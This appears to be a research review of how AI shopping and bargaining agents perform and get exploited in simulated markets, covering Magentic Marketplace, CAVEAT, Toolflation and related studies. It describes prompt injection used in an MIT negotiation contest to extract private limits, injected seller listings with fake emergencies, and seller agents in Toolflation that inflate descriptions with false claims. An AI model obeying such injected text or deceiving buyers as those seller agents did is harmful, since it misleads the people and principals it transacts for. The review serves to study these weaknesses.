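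A shopping service could likewise have its software reject any purchase over the user's budget. This would have prevented the $900 iPhone deal but would not help an agent bargain.

### Prompts that people revised to win

In most of these games, the researchers write one set of instructions and don't revise it. But for a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited participants to write prompts for negotiating agents and refine them before the contest. According to MIT Sloan, the university's business school, participants came from more than 40 countries and their agents played over 180,000 negotiations. The games ranged from simple sales to contracts with several issues to settle.

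Vaccaro and colleagues found that established principles of human negotiation still applied. Warm agents tended to do better, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value. Some participants also used tactics specific to software, including prompt injection. MIT Sloan reports that one agent got its opponents to reveal private information. In the laptop game, a seller that learned the buyer's $1,200 limit this way could ask for $1,195 and refuse to move, without first having to find the limit by trial and error.

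The competition is closer to a real market than a tournament with standard prompts is, because participants had time to experiment and a reason to be inventive. But each participant was trying to do well against the whole field. A tactic that took everything from one agent but failed against a hundred others would have ranked poorly, even though it would suit a seller who knew that most of its customers used that agent. The rankings therefore don't measure how much the best-prepared opponent could have taken from a particular agent.

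Changing the model may also be more effective than revising the instructions. After employees traded books through agents, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reran the markets with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

### Negotiators trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model plays many games and receives a numerical reward for each. Training then makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. A seller with enough computing power could use this method to train a model to bargain against a popular shopping agent.

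*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives an idea of the possible gains, though the trained agent was the buyer. The researchers trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen3-30B, to bargain down prices, then tested it against a seller it had not encountered before, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 set to reason at length. The trained buyer captured 41% of the bargaining range, compared with 18% for the best untrained buyer, GPT-5.4 itself. It never exceeded its budget in these games, and it did better than much larger models.

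GPT-5.4, a strong model, conceded more than twice as much to a smaller buyer model that had practised bargaining, which should worry developers of seller agents. The buyer had not practised against GPT-5.4, so it probably succeeded through general bargaining skill rather than knowledge of that model's quirks. Practising against GPT-5.4 might have increased the buyer's share further.

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), the trained agent is a seller that negotiates with several buyers at once. Each buyer has a private budget, and the seller has a limited number of messages to divide between finding the richest buyer and bargaining with that buyer. During training, the seller learned to open with high prices and to probe buyers for signs of a larger budget. It earned substantially more than leading untrained models in the same role, and its methods also worked on buyers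 with unfamiliar budgets and negotiating styles.

Training does not always make a model better at bargaining. Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen models, first to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, then by reinforcement learning against a fixed GPT-4.1. When the smaller of the two bought from GPT-4.1, its share of the surplus rose from 22.4% to 40.8% after the imitation stage, then fell to 20.4% after reinforcement learning.

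The researchers attribute the decline to the reward. A good deal earned the model a positive score for surplus, while walking away and accepting a losing deal both earned zero. Closing a deal could therefore raise the model's score but never lower it, so the model learned to close deals. When the larger model was selling to GPT-4.1, imitation had cut the share of possible sales it completed from 97.3% to 49.3%, because it held out for better terms. Reinforcement learning raised that figure to 99.0%, but the model's share of the surplus fell back to about where it had started.

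To exploit a fixed target, the designer therefore needs both access to it and a reward for the right behaviour. The search in *Profit is the Red Team* rewarded the opponent's profit directly and roughly doubled or tripled what the opponent earned. This is still the most direct measurement of what a tuned opponent can gain in a short bargaining game.

### Whether practice made agents harder to exploit

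An agent can score better at bargaining without becoming harder to exploit. The trained buyer avoided a common failure by staying within its budget against GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 had not been looking for ways to beat it. A developer would learn more by freezing the trained buyer and tuning a new seller against it, as the Go researchers did with their opponent.

Bergemann and colleagues tested their trained models against OpenAI's o3-mini, which was absent from training, but they did not tune new opponents. In games where no deal should have happened, the smaller Qwen model sold at a loss to o3-mini 4% of the time before training. Imitation cut this to 0.25%, or one game in 400. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then raised it to 6.5%, or 26 games, which was higher than before any training.

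The larger Qwen model sold at a loss in at most 0.25% of these games at every stage, against both opponents. The researchers could not tell whether this was due to its size or its earlier training. They suggest explicitly penalising loss-making deals and training against a variety of opponents, either of which might have protected the smaller model. The prompt rules in *Profit is the Red Team* were more successful, but only against attacks already found.

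No one appears to have published a search for the best way to exploit a particular agent in a marketplace with many competing buyers and sellers. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* comes closest, but it has only one seller, so the buyers cannot buy from anyone else. Competition might limit how much a seller could extract, but a marketplace might also give it more ways to manipulate agents, such as replying faster than its rivals or buying a higher place in the search results.

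### What a ten-round game can detect

Short games reveal some weaknesses even against an opponent that doesn't adapt from one game to the next. Gemini-2.5-Flash's rapid concessions were obvious from its offers, and the early models' responses to insults and pressure were obvious from the transcripts. The games are much less reliable for estimating how much a weakness will cost. For example, GPT-4.1's bad sales would have appeared to cost it nothing in a tournament without o3.

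Some weaknesses cannot appear in this format. A buyer with only one seller cannot favour the first offer over a better one from someone else. It also has little reason to walk away, because it gets nothing if it does. Accepting $1,190 for the laptop in the last round is sensible under these rules, but would be foolish in a market where a competitor sells the same laptop for $1,000.

Each buyer in the Yale games also receives an exact limit on what it can pay for the item. A seller can bluff about its costs or its patience, but it cannot gain by hiding a laptop's cracked screen, because the damage doesn't change the buyer's limit. Each game starts afresh, so running more of them would not show whether a buyer that overpaid would learn to avoid that seller.

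## Simulated two-sided markets and the first offer

A buyer's agent that dislikes one seller's offer can ask another seller. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues from Microsoft and Arizona State University tested how well agents use that option in a simulated two-sided agent market, which they released as open-source software in October 2025. The agents bought well when they had a few good businesses to choose from. They did worse with more choice, and they usually accepted the first proposal they received.

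### How a purchase works

In Magentic Marketplace, customers' and businesses' agents deal with each other through a central server, which accepts five actions:

1. Search returns a list of businesses with their names and descriptions.
2. A text message asks or answers a question.
3. An order proposal lists items, quantities and prices.
4. A payment accepts a particular proposal.
5. Receive fetches any messages that are waiting for the agent.

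Only customers' agents can search and pay, and only businesses' agents can make proposals. Microsoft's *Marketplace Protocol*, part of the software's documentation, describes a typical purchase, in which the customer's agent searches and messages the businesses it finds. A business's agent fetches the message and replies with a proposal. The customer's agent fetches the proposal and pays, and the business's agent confirms the payment.

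A new proposal waits on the server until the customer's agent next checks for messages, so an agent that finds one proposal and pays at once will never see a better one that arrives a moment later. The order in which proposals arrive also has little to do with their quality. According to Microsoft's *Agents*, a business's software checks for messages, answers any it finds and otherwise pauses before checking again. A restaurant can therefore reply first because its software happened to check at the right moment.

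Bansal and colleagues invented all the customers and businesses. One version of the market has Mexican restaurants and the other has building contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating at a restaurant or background checks for a contractor's crew. For each customer, the researchers generated several businesses that sell the right items at different prices, but gave only some of them the right amenities. The customer's agent does not know the prices or amenities at the start and has to ask.

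The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each condition five times. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and three smaller models that anyone can download: GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-14b and Qwen3-4b.

### Scoring a purchase

Each purchase gets a score, which Bansal and colleagues call the customer's utility:

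utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items, so a customer who pays the average price for a suitable order gains as much as the restaurant takes in.

One of the simulated customers wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Suppose the dish costs $11 on average, which makes its value $22. Three restaurants make offers:

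- The first has both amenities and charges $10. The utility is 22 × 1 − 10 = $12.
- The second also has both but charges $13. The utility is 22 × 1 − 13 = $9.
- The third charges only $9 but has no live music. The utility is 22 × 0 − 9 = −$9.

Choosing the more expensive of the two suitable restaurants costs the customer $3, while choosing the unsuitable one costs $21, although many real diners would still enjoy the meal. Consumer welfare, the sum of these scores, therefore depends much more on whether agents find suitable businesses than on whether they compare prices.

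### Welfare with perfect and ordinary search

Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with simple rules that use different amounts of information. One rule picks at random from the businesses that sell the right items. Another picks the cheapest of those businesses and ignores amenities. A better-informed rule picks at random from the businesses that have both the items and the amenities. Always choosing the cheapest business that has both gives the best possible result.

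The experiments used two kinds of search. With perfect search, the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request. With ordinary search, the agent wrote its own query, and the software compared that query with the businesses' menus and returned results in pages of ten.

Under ordinary search, the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models all beat the two rules that ignored amenities. As a group, they did not beat the rule that picked at random from the suitable businesses. Asking questions helped them avoid many bad purchases, but they would have done better picking at random from a reliable list of suitable businesses, without comparing prices.

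Perfect search brought the best agents close to the maximum. Bansal and colleagues list GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash as very close. *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's blog post about the study, lists GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the two Claude models, but not Gemini. GPT-OSS-20b outperformed the larger GPT-4o among restaurants under both kinds of search. Qwen3-14b did badly everywhere. It sometimes stopped before paying, and sometimes bought from one business after another without comparing them.

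### More search results, worse purchases

Bansal and colleagues varied the number of results from 3 to 100 under ordinary search. Longer lists lowered welfare for every model, even though an agent can read 100 results far faster than a person can and so ought to benefit from them. Among restaurants in the larger market, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a setting in which the model writes very little working before it acts, so its result may be a poor guide to what GPT-5 could do at full effort.

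The table gives approximate figures from Microsoft's charts and text. The best possible total was about $2,200, or $22 for each of the 100 customers.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Messages sent per customer with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 | 5 to 10 |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 | 5 to 10 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 | more than 110 |
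| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | $2,000 | $1,100 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 | 10 to 15 |

Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list, but contacting more did not guarantee a better result. Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote to every business it found, and its welfare still fell by about a fifth. GPT-4.1 sent only a handful of messages and ended with the highest total welfare. Bansal and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 was better at guessing from the descriptions which businesses were worth contacting.

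Unsuitable orders can explain a fall as large as Sonnet 4's, which overpaying cannot easily do because a customer who pays the average price for a suitable order keeps half its value. In the flautas example, a suitable order at $11 scores $11 and an unsuitable one scores −$11. If every customer pays $11 and a third of the orders are unsuitable, average utility drops from $11 to $3.67, a fall of two-thirds. Microsoft reports that Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted, which fits this explanation. If so, the agent's own mistakes caused most of the loss, and sellers did not need a clever strategy to bring it about.

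Bansal and colleagues propose that first-proposal bias made matters worse. An agent that writes to many unsuitable businesses fills its context window with irrelevant conversation, and the earliest replies are more likely to be poor. If it also tends to accept an early reply, a longer list gives it more chances to buy the wrong thing. The researchers did not test this hypothesis by changing the agents' stopping habits while keeping the list the same.

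### The first proposal wins

To measure first-proposal bias, Bansal and colleagues recorded whether each agent paid for the first, second or third proposal it received. Across models and both kinds of business, agents chose the first between 60% and 100% of the time. Microsoft's post charts these shares for several models:

| Model | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
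| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Position in the search results mattered much less. In a separate test that listed three identical businesses and varied only their order, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4b favoured the end of the list, choosing the third restaurant 57.1% of the time and the third contractor 66.7%. The models that chose evenly from a list still stopped at the first proposal, which suggests that the problem is when they stop rather than how they read.

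The study's best-known figure, a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond first, is less solid than the underlying finding that responding first helps. Among contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, an advantage of only 4.5 to 1. For Sonnet 4.5 the ratio is 14 to 1, but its denominator is very small.

All the shares in the table and both of GPT-4.1's figures are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each model made about 15 purchases in the test. Five runs with three customers would produce that number, and the example in *run*, Microsoft's instructions for starting a simulation, uses a market called mexican_3_9, presumably three customers and nine businesses. If so, Sonnet 4.5's 6.7% is a single purchase, and one more customer switching from the first proposal to the third would have cut its ratio of first to third proposals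 from 14 to 6.5. With 15 purchases, 14 is the highest ratio possible for a model that took any third proposals, so the 30-fold figure must come from pooled results or a larger sample.

The habit of taking the first proposal is unlikely to be due to chance. If purchases are independent, an agent that picked one of three proposals at random would take the first at least 12 times in only about one of every 3,500 sets of 15 purchases. GPT-4.1's nine out of 15 is weaker evidence, since chance would produce a result at least that high about 3% of the time.

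### Whether taking the first offer cost anything

Bansal and colleagues describe the businesses in their search-position test as identical, but they do not say how the proposals compared in their test of first-proposal bias. If the proposals were identical, the agents lost nothing by taking the first one, although a seller could exploit the habit. If the proposals differed, the agents may have missed better deals, but the researchers report only which proposal the agents chose, not how much they could have saved. In either case, the results do not support a dollar figure for the cost of the bias.

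The welfare results suggest that agents lost little by taking the first offer when every available business was a good match. Under perfect search, GPT-4.1 came close to the maximum possible welfare, which would have been difficult if taking the first offer had reduced welfare much. A rough calculation also suggests a small loss. Suppose suitable restaurants are equally likely to charge $9, $10, $11, $12 or $13 for the flautas. An agent that takes the first offer pays $11 on average, for a surplus of $11. One that waits for three offers and takes the cheapest pays $9.80 on average, for a surplus of $12.20, so taking the first offer loses $1.20, or about a tenth of the surplus.

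The agents had a reason to wait for more offers, because their instructions were to find a business that met all the requirements at the lowest price. An agent with only one offer cannot know whether it is the lowest. The scoring rule does not penalise delay, and the software lets a customer's agent take 100 steps by default, which leaves plenty of room to fetch messages again. In the flautas example, an agent holding an $11 offer would save an average of 60 cents by looking at one more offer.

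*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) works out the best policy for a customer who, unlike these agents, pays to inspect each firm. The customer ranks the firms by how promising they are, checks them in that order, drops any firm that fails a check and buys from the first one that passes every check. Like the agents, this customer takes the first acceptable option, but the ranking justifies doing so. In Magentic Marketplace, the order depends on how fast firms reply, so that justification doesn't apply.

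It is also not certain what the agents did before the first proposal arrived. An agent can ask several businesses about prices by text message, choose one and then wait for its formal proposal. Another can contact one business at a time and buy from the first suitable one. Both would be recorded as accepting the first proposal they received, although only the second failed to compare businesses. Gagan Bansal is less charitable in a talk published with *Magentic Marketplace*, saying that the agents "never even looked at the alternatives". Data on how many businesses each agent questioned before paying would help to settle this.

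A better experiment would have a cheaper offer arrive later. For example, every agent could receive an offer of $13 and then, two steps later, one of $10 from an equally suitable restaurant. The researcher could widen the price gap to find how large a saving makes the agents wait.

### Sellers that could have used the habit

The business agents in Magentic Marketplace could respond to a customer's questions, but they did not learn from one customer to the next. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that neither the agents nor the environment in their static markets had to adapt to past requests and outcomes. Even in their separate test of dishonest sellers, the businesses used text that the researchers had written in advance.

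A static market shows only part of the harm that an agent's habit of taking the first offer could cause. Suppose ingredients cost $6 and every restaurant charges $11, so each sale earns $5. If orders were split according to Sonnet 4.5's shares, the restaurant that always replies first would earn an average of $4.67 per request, and the one that always replies third would earn 33 cents. The slow restaurant cannot fix this by cutting its price, because the agent usually pays without reading its offer. Bansal and colleagues warn of an arms race in response speed.

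The fast restaurant could also raise its price after every sale, like the adaptive seller in the earlier pricing example. Its gain would depend on the price at which the agents start refusing, which the experiment did not measure. The researchers told each agent the average total price of its items, so an agent might accept $13 immediately and still refuse $20.

### Lists of options and newer models

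No one appears to have published a rerun of the first-proposal test with 2026 models. Newer studies test related habits, mostly by showing an agent several options at once instead of having sellers reply one by one.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models on 3,600 hotel choices, using the details of 179 real hotels in New York City. Each model saw every set of options twice, in a different order the second time. Five small or older models chose almost entirely by position. Llama 3.2 1B chose the first-listed option every time, and the other four did so in 88% to 99.5% of cases. The remaining 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the hotels themselves, though some still leaned towards one position.

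Kireyev treats the first-proposal effect in Magentic Marketplace as a test that a model must pass before anyone can study its preferences. But the test lists all the options together, so a model that never had to wait for later proposals can pass it and still accept the first one in a market. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, engaged with the hotels, while the larger GPT-4.1 accepted 60% of contractors' first proposals.

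Kireyev's method does offer a way to put a price on order effects. It gives each hotel a score based on its price and features, then estimates the chance that the model chooses hotel A over hotel B, where A comes first:

chance of choosing A = σ(c + score of A − score of B)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and c is the amount added to A's score for being first. If the hotels are otherwise identical, A's chance of being chosen is 50% when c is 0 and 80% when c is 1.39. If each extra dollar on the nightly price lowers a hotel's score by 0.02, then with c at 1.39, A could charge about $70 more than its rival (1.39 / 0.02) and still win half the bookings.

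*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) similarly measures a marketing message's influence on a shopping agent by the price premium the message can offset. It also found that agents favor options that come first, so strongly that any test based on their choices has to control for this bias. A researcher could use the same price measure to estimate how many dollars a restaurant gains by replying a second sooner, which would be far more useful than a ratio of selection rates.

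List position seems to matter more in some settings than it did in Magentic Marketplace. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* cites ACES, a benchmark in which shopping agents based on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose products from the top half of the selection 77% of the time. Position probably mattered less in Magentic because its search results contained only names and descriptions, so an agent had to write to a business before it could buy. On an ordinary shopping page, an agent can choose as soon as it sees an acceptable product.

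An agent that reads the options properly can still be exploited. Kireyev found that two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B, were nearly indifferent to price up to about $200 a night and much less willing to book above that. A hotel that knew this could raise a $150 room to $199 and lose few bookings from these models. Given the same choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Some of the difference pays for better hotels, which the traveller may never have asked for.

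### A measured loss from stopping early

The best evidence that stopping early makes agents buy worse products comes from *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, built nine realistic shopping and booking websites, which the agents operated through a browser, as most real shopping agents do. Each task had exactly one best product, which met all the user's requirements and was the best on every preference the user had stated.

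Li and colleagues ran each task on two versions of the same site, with the same products, prices and request. One version was neutral, and the other used eight common sales techniques, including paid placement, biased rankings and fees that appear late in the purchase. The site promoted products chosen at random from all but the best one. Because only the presentation changed, the difference in results measures how easily a site could steer the agent.

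On tasks with about 70 products, agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of episodes on the neutral sites and 17.3% on the non-neutral ones. Li and colleagues also tested the techniques one at a time on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, set to low reasoning effort. On the neutral version of a general shopping site, it found the best product every time. Using all eight techniques together lowered its success rate to 51.7%. Paid placement alone accounted for most of that drop, lowering the rate to 63.3%, while biased ranking alone lowered it to 75%.

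Another experiment separates seeing a product from choosing it. The researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 episodes and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Most agents had therefore found the product and rejected it, then changed their decision when it appeared early.

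The largest test had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. On the neutral site, GPT-5.6-Sol, now at high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of episodes. Claude Sonnet 4 had trouble with 100 restaurants, but this result suggests that a strong 2026 model can handle a much larger selection. On the site with the sales techniques, however, GPT-5.6-Sol failed in all 50 episodes. Each time, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the basic requirements, although the best one was further down.

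This is close to what the Magentic agents did, and here the habit led to measurably worse purchases. Li and colleagues point out that stopping after a few acceptable options is sensible when the first results are a fair sample, but not when someone with other interests decides what comes first. The size of the loss in dollars is still unknown, because the study mainly measured how often the agent bought the best product, not how much worse the alternatives were. Its websites were also fixed counterparties that no one had tuned to a particular model.

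Agents can also give too much weight to whatever their own principal mentions first. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Sol for products with two equally important qualities, such as low weight and long battery life in a laptop, and changed only the order in which the request mentioned them. Of the products it had inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned quality in 45 of 50 episodes with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. A site that could guess the wording of a request would know which feature to promote.

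### Making agents wait and compare

More reasoning helps in some cases. On the general shopping site with all eight techniques in use, GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate rose from 51.7% at low effort to 90% at high effort. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% to about 50% at medium effort, then stopped improving. However, GPT-5.6-Sol failed every time at high effort on the 88-page version. A user who pays for more reasoning may therefore get an agent that compares the products on the first page more carefully but doesn't search the second.

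Li and colleagues had more success by changing the procedure around the model. Their software makes the agent write down exactly what the user wants before it starts browsing, keep searching until it has evidence that nothing better remains, and verify its decision before it buys. This raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate on the 88-page site from zero to 80%, and that of GPT-5.6-Terra, a weaker model in the same family, from 11.7% to 66.7% on a set of smaller tasks. The models did not change, so much of the original failure came from how the agents organised their search.

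The procedure did little for Qwen3.5-27B, a weaker model, because instructions to carry out a long search only help an agent that is able to do so. The model reached only 4.2% with the procedure, and 22.9% after the researchers trained it on examples of agents following the same steps.

The equivalent fix for Magentic Marketplace would be to stop the agent from paying until it has collected several proposals or a deadline has passed. Software could enforce this, as it can enforce a budget. Or the marketplace could hold all the proposals for a request and deliver them together in random order, so that a fast reply would have no advantage. The results from *PriceBench* and the search-position test suggest that capable models would compare the proposals reasonably well. Neither fix appears to have been tested in published work on a market where sellers' agents make the offers.

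Sellers would also have time to adapt to a waiting rule. If an agent always collects three proposals, one owner could register three restaurants, reply quickly from each and set all three prices high. A deadline is harder to manipulate this way, because honest competitors can still reply before it expires. Such adaptations might have time to develop in *BazaarBench* (2026), where 100 agents trade second-hand goods for 30 simulated days and keep their histories and inventories throughout. The agents run on 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The platform records their messages and actions, so researchers could check how many sellers a buyer consulted before it paid.

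## Simulated markets with deceptive sellers

A seller can win sales without lying by replying first. A dishonest seller can win more, because a buyer's agent often knows only what the seller has written about the goods. In tests, strong models did well against false text that never changed, but sometimes did very badly in markets where sellers kept rewriting their listings.

### How a listing can mislead an agent

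Sellers can invent credentials, such as awards, certificates or expert endorsements. They can fake popularity with made-up customer numbers, sales rankings or reviews. They can also lie about competitors, as when a restaurant warns that its rivals are unsafe so that the agent never contacts them. These tricks all work on people, and Bansal and colleagues worry that models trained on human writing may have inherited the same weaknesses.

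Prompt injection, by contrast, is text disguised as an instruction to the agent. A basic version is a command to choose this seller. A stronger one combines a fake emergency with a ban on dealing with named rivals. Even an agent that judges products very well could fall for this, because the text doesn't rely on convincing it that the product is good.

Sellers can also spread misleading text over several pages. *AgentLAB* (2026) planted persuasive text in search results and product pages, which led shopping agents to choose options two to three times as expensive. In one example, the agent spent $49.99 after seeing prices as low as $13.71. Without the planted text, agents chose products at or near the lowest price.

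### Magentic Marketplace's test of fixed text

Bansal and colleagues tried these tricks in Magentic Marketplace, the simulated market in which agents usually accepted the first proposal. They wrote six kinds of business description. One was an honest control, and the others used invented credentials, invented popularity, fear of competitors, basic prompt injection and strong prompt injection. They measured the average number of payments, out of a possible three, that the manipulating business received over repeated runs.

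Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no susceptibility to any of the five tricks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, and the manipulating business usually averaged less than one payment. The exception was Gemini under strong prompt injection in the restaurant market, where the average was 1.6. (Bansal and colleagues write that it dropped to 1.6, but on this measure a higher figure means more money for the manipulator.)

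GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b did much worse. Prompt injection often led them to send every payment to the manipulator, and ordinary persuasion also raised the manipulator's income. Fake credentials and false claims of popularity worked especially well on GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b. Qwen3-14b paid manipulators very little, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

The samples were small. With five runs per condition, each model would have made at most 15 purchases, and Gemini's average of 1.6 per run would be eight of them. A trick that works one time in ten would fail 15 times in a row about 21% of the time, so a clean record in one condition is weak evidence that a model resists the trick. Sonnet 4.5's result is more convincing because it held across five tricks and two markets. The measure also doesn't include customers' losses. A customer whose agent believed in a fake award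 may still have got the right meal at a fair price.

These sellers were not adaptive, because the researchers wrote the text once and nobody revised it after a failure. When Sonnet 4.5 ignored an invented award, the restaurant did not try a more modest award or a different kind of claim. Much of the text was also crude, with capital letters and boasts that few honest restaurants would make. The test is good evidence that some models of 2025 could ignore blatant manipulation, but it provides little evidence about a seller with time to find out which claims work on a particular model.

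### What agents reward in a mock store

A seller who wants to improve a listing first needs to know what the agent responds to. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured this in ACES, the mock online store mentioned earlier. Each page shows eight products of one type, such as toothpaste or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent looks at a screenshot and picks a product. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight product types, shuffling the positions and randomly changing prices, ratings, review counts and labels. This randomization let them work out how much each label influenced the agents.

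The table shows how three changes affect a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| An endorsement from the store | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| An average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Allouah and colleagues also converted these effects into prices. In their model, a label adds an amount a to a product's score, and the score falls by b times the natural logarithm of the price. The label therefore offsets a price increase of:

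e^(a/b) − 1

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, a product endorsed by the store could cost 92% more than it would without the endorsement and sell just as well (a = 1.06, b = 1.62). The figure is 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A product's position also affected how often it was chosen, but the effect differed by model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner, while GPT-4.1 had a strong bias toward the left-hand column. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

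None of this involved deception, and a sensible human shopper would also trust a store's endorsement and good ratings, but a seller could profit by faking them. The results suggest that, with these models, a seller who bought enough reviews to lift an average rating by 0.1 could raise the price by between about a quarter and two-thirds without losing sales. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored the invented awards in Magentic's descriptions but responded strongly to a short label where a store would normally put one, so the effect of a claim may depend partly on where it appears.

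Claims in the seller's own text can also offset a higher price. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measures the size of the price premium each claim can offset. With GPT-4o, a claim of over 1,000 customers offset just 1.3%. Calling the product a best-seller with over 10,000 customers offset 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 product, and a recommendation from relevant experts offset 19.8%. With Claude Sonnet, the last two claims offset less than 2% each, partly because the model's choices are so sensitive to price.

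The experiment treated every claim as true. But an agent that cannot check a customer count will respond to a false count as it would to a true one, so a dishonest seller can overstate the number.

### One rewrite by a seller's agent

Allouah and colleagues next gave one seller in the store an agent of its own. They first recorded which products a buyer's agent chose in 200 trials, then picked a product at random from those that had sold at least once. The seller's agent saw the page, the product's features and every competitor's market share. The researchers let it rewrite only the product's description and instructed it not to invent features. They then repeated the 200 trials with the new description and the same product positions.

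The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most of the gain came from a quarter of the combinations of product type and buyer model, in which share rose by 9 to 23.6 points. In the rest, the change was not statistically significant.

The seller's agent had one attempt and could not lie, so a seller who tested several versions and kept the best would probably have gained more. *A Cue's Hidden Price* tried a simple search of this kind on headphones. It scored nine claims, kept the strongest and retested it. In the retest, the claim offset a price premium 13.3 percentage points higher than the nine claims did on average.

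Sellers already have the access they need for such a search. *E-GEO* (2025) studies generative engine optimization, the practice of writing web content so that language models recommend it. It notes that a seller can pay to query a language model as a reasonable imitation of a shopping assistant and test wording on it. *Agentic Share-of-Search* (2026) describes a tool that sends shopping agents' queries on a seller's behalf and uses the answers to guide decisions about individual products.

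A model update can undo a seller's work tuning its listings. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose products from the bottom row of the mock store, while the official release tended to choose from the top row. Sellers would have to retest their listings after each update, but those with an automated search could do so with little effort.

### Sellers that rewrite their listings every round

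Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, built a market in which all the sellers revise their text and the buyers run on models from mid-2026. The goods are real software tools that fetch data, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. A buyer receives a question, such as a product's bestseller rank, and must pick one tool from ten short descriptions. The researchers had already run every tool on every product and account, so they knew whether the chosen tool would have answered. On Amazon, the best tool could answer 92% of the questions and four of the ten could answer none. A buyer choosing at random would succeed 28% of the time.

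Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds. The agent had access to what its own tool returned, all the current descriptions, and how often buyers chose each tool in the previous round. Its instructions set one objective, to be selected more often, and did not mention exaggeration or honesty. The buyers ran on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The sellers ran on one of those two models or on Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Gemini 3.8 Flash. All ten sellers in a market used the same model.

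With every seller model, the tool descriptions promised more kinds of data over time, including some that the tools usually failed to return. Tang and colleagues call this toolflation. Toolflation did buyers little harm with four of the five models. In those markets, buyers' success rate never ended more than seven points below its starting level, and it rose in 11 of 16 because more detailed descriptions helped buyers match tools to questions.

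Sellers that ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote final Amazon descriptions containing an average of 4.7 claims that the sellers' own information contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for any other model. They also copied popular rivals until the descriptions looked alike. Buyers' success rate fell from 88–89% to 29–31% on Amazon, barely better than chance, and from 74–80% to 40% on Instagram. The buyers could not tell the tools apart, so they chose the first one listed for 61–79% of questions. One of the Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details that could not answer any of the questions, yet it attracted buyers whenever its description presented it as a tool for fetching product data.

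Some of the best tools lost sales even where buyers were doing well. With the original descriptions, the best Amazon tool received about 63% of buyers' choices. Its share fell to 49% when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the descriptions and 21% when DeepSeek did, but rose to 70% with Claude Opus 5. The same text could also affect the two buyers very differently. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the descriptions, the best Amazon tool ended with 90% of the Claude buyer's choices and 8% of the GPT buyer's. A seller that knew which model its customers used could therefore write for that model.

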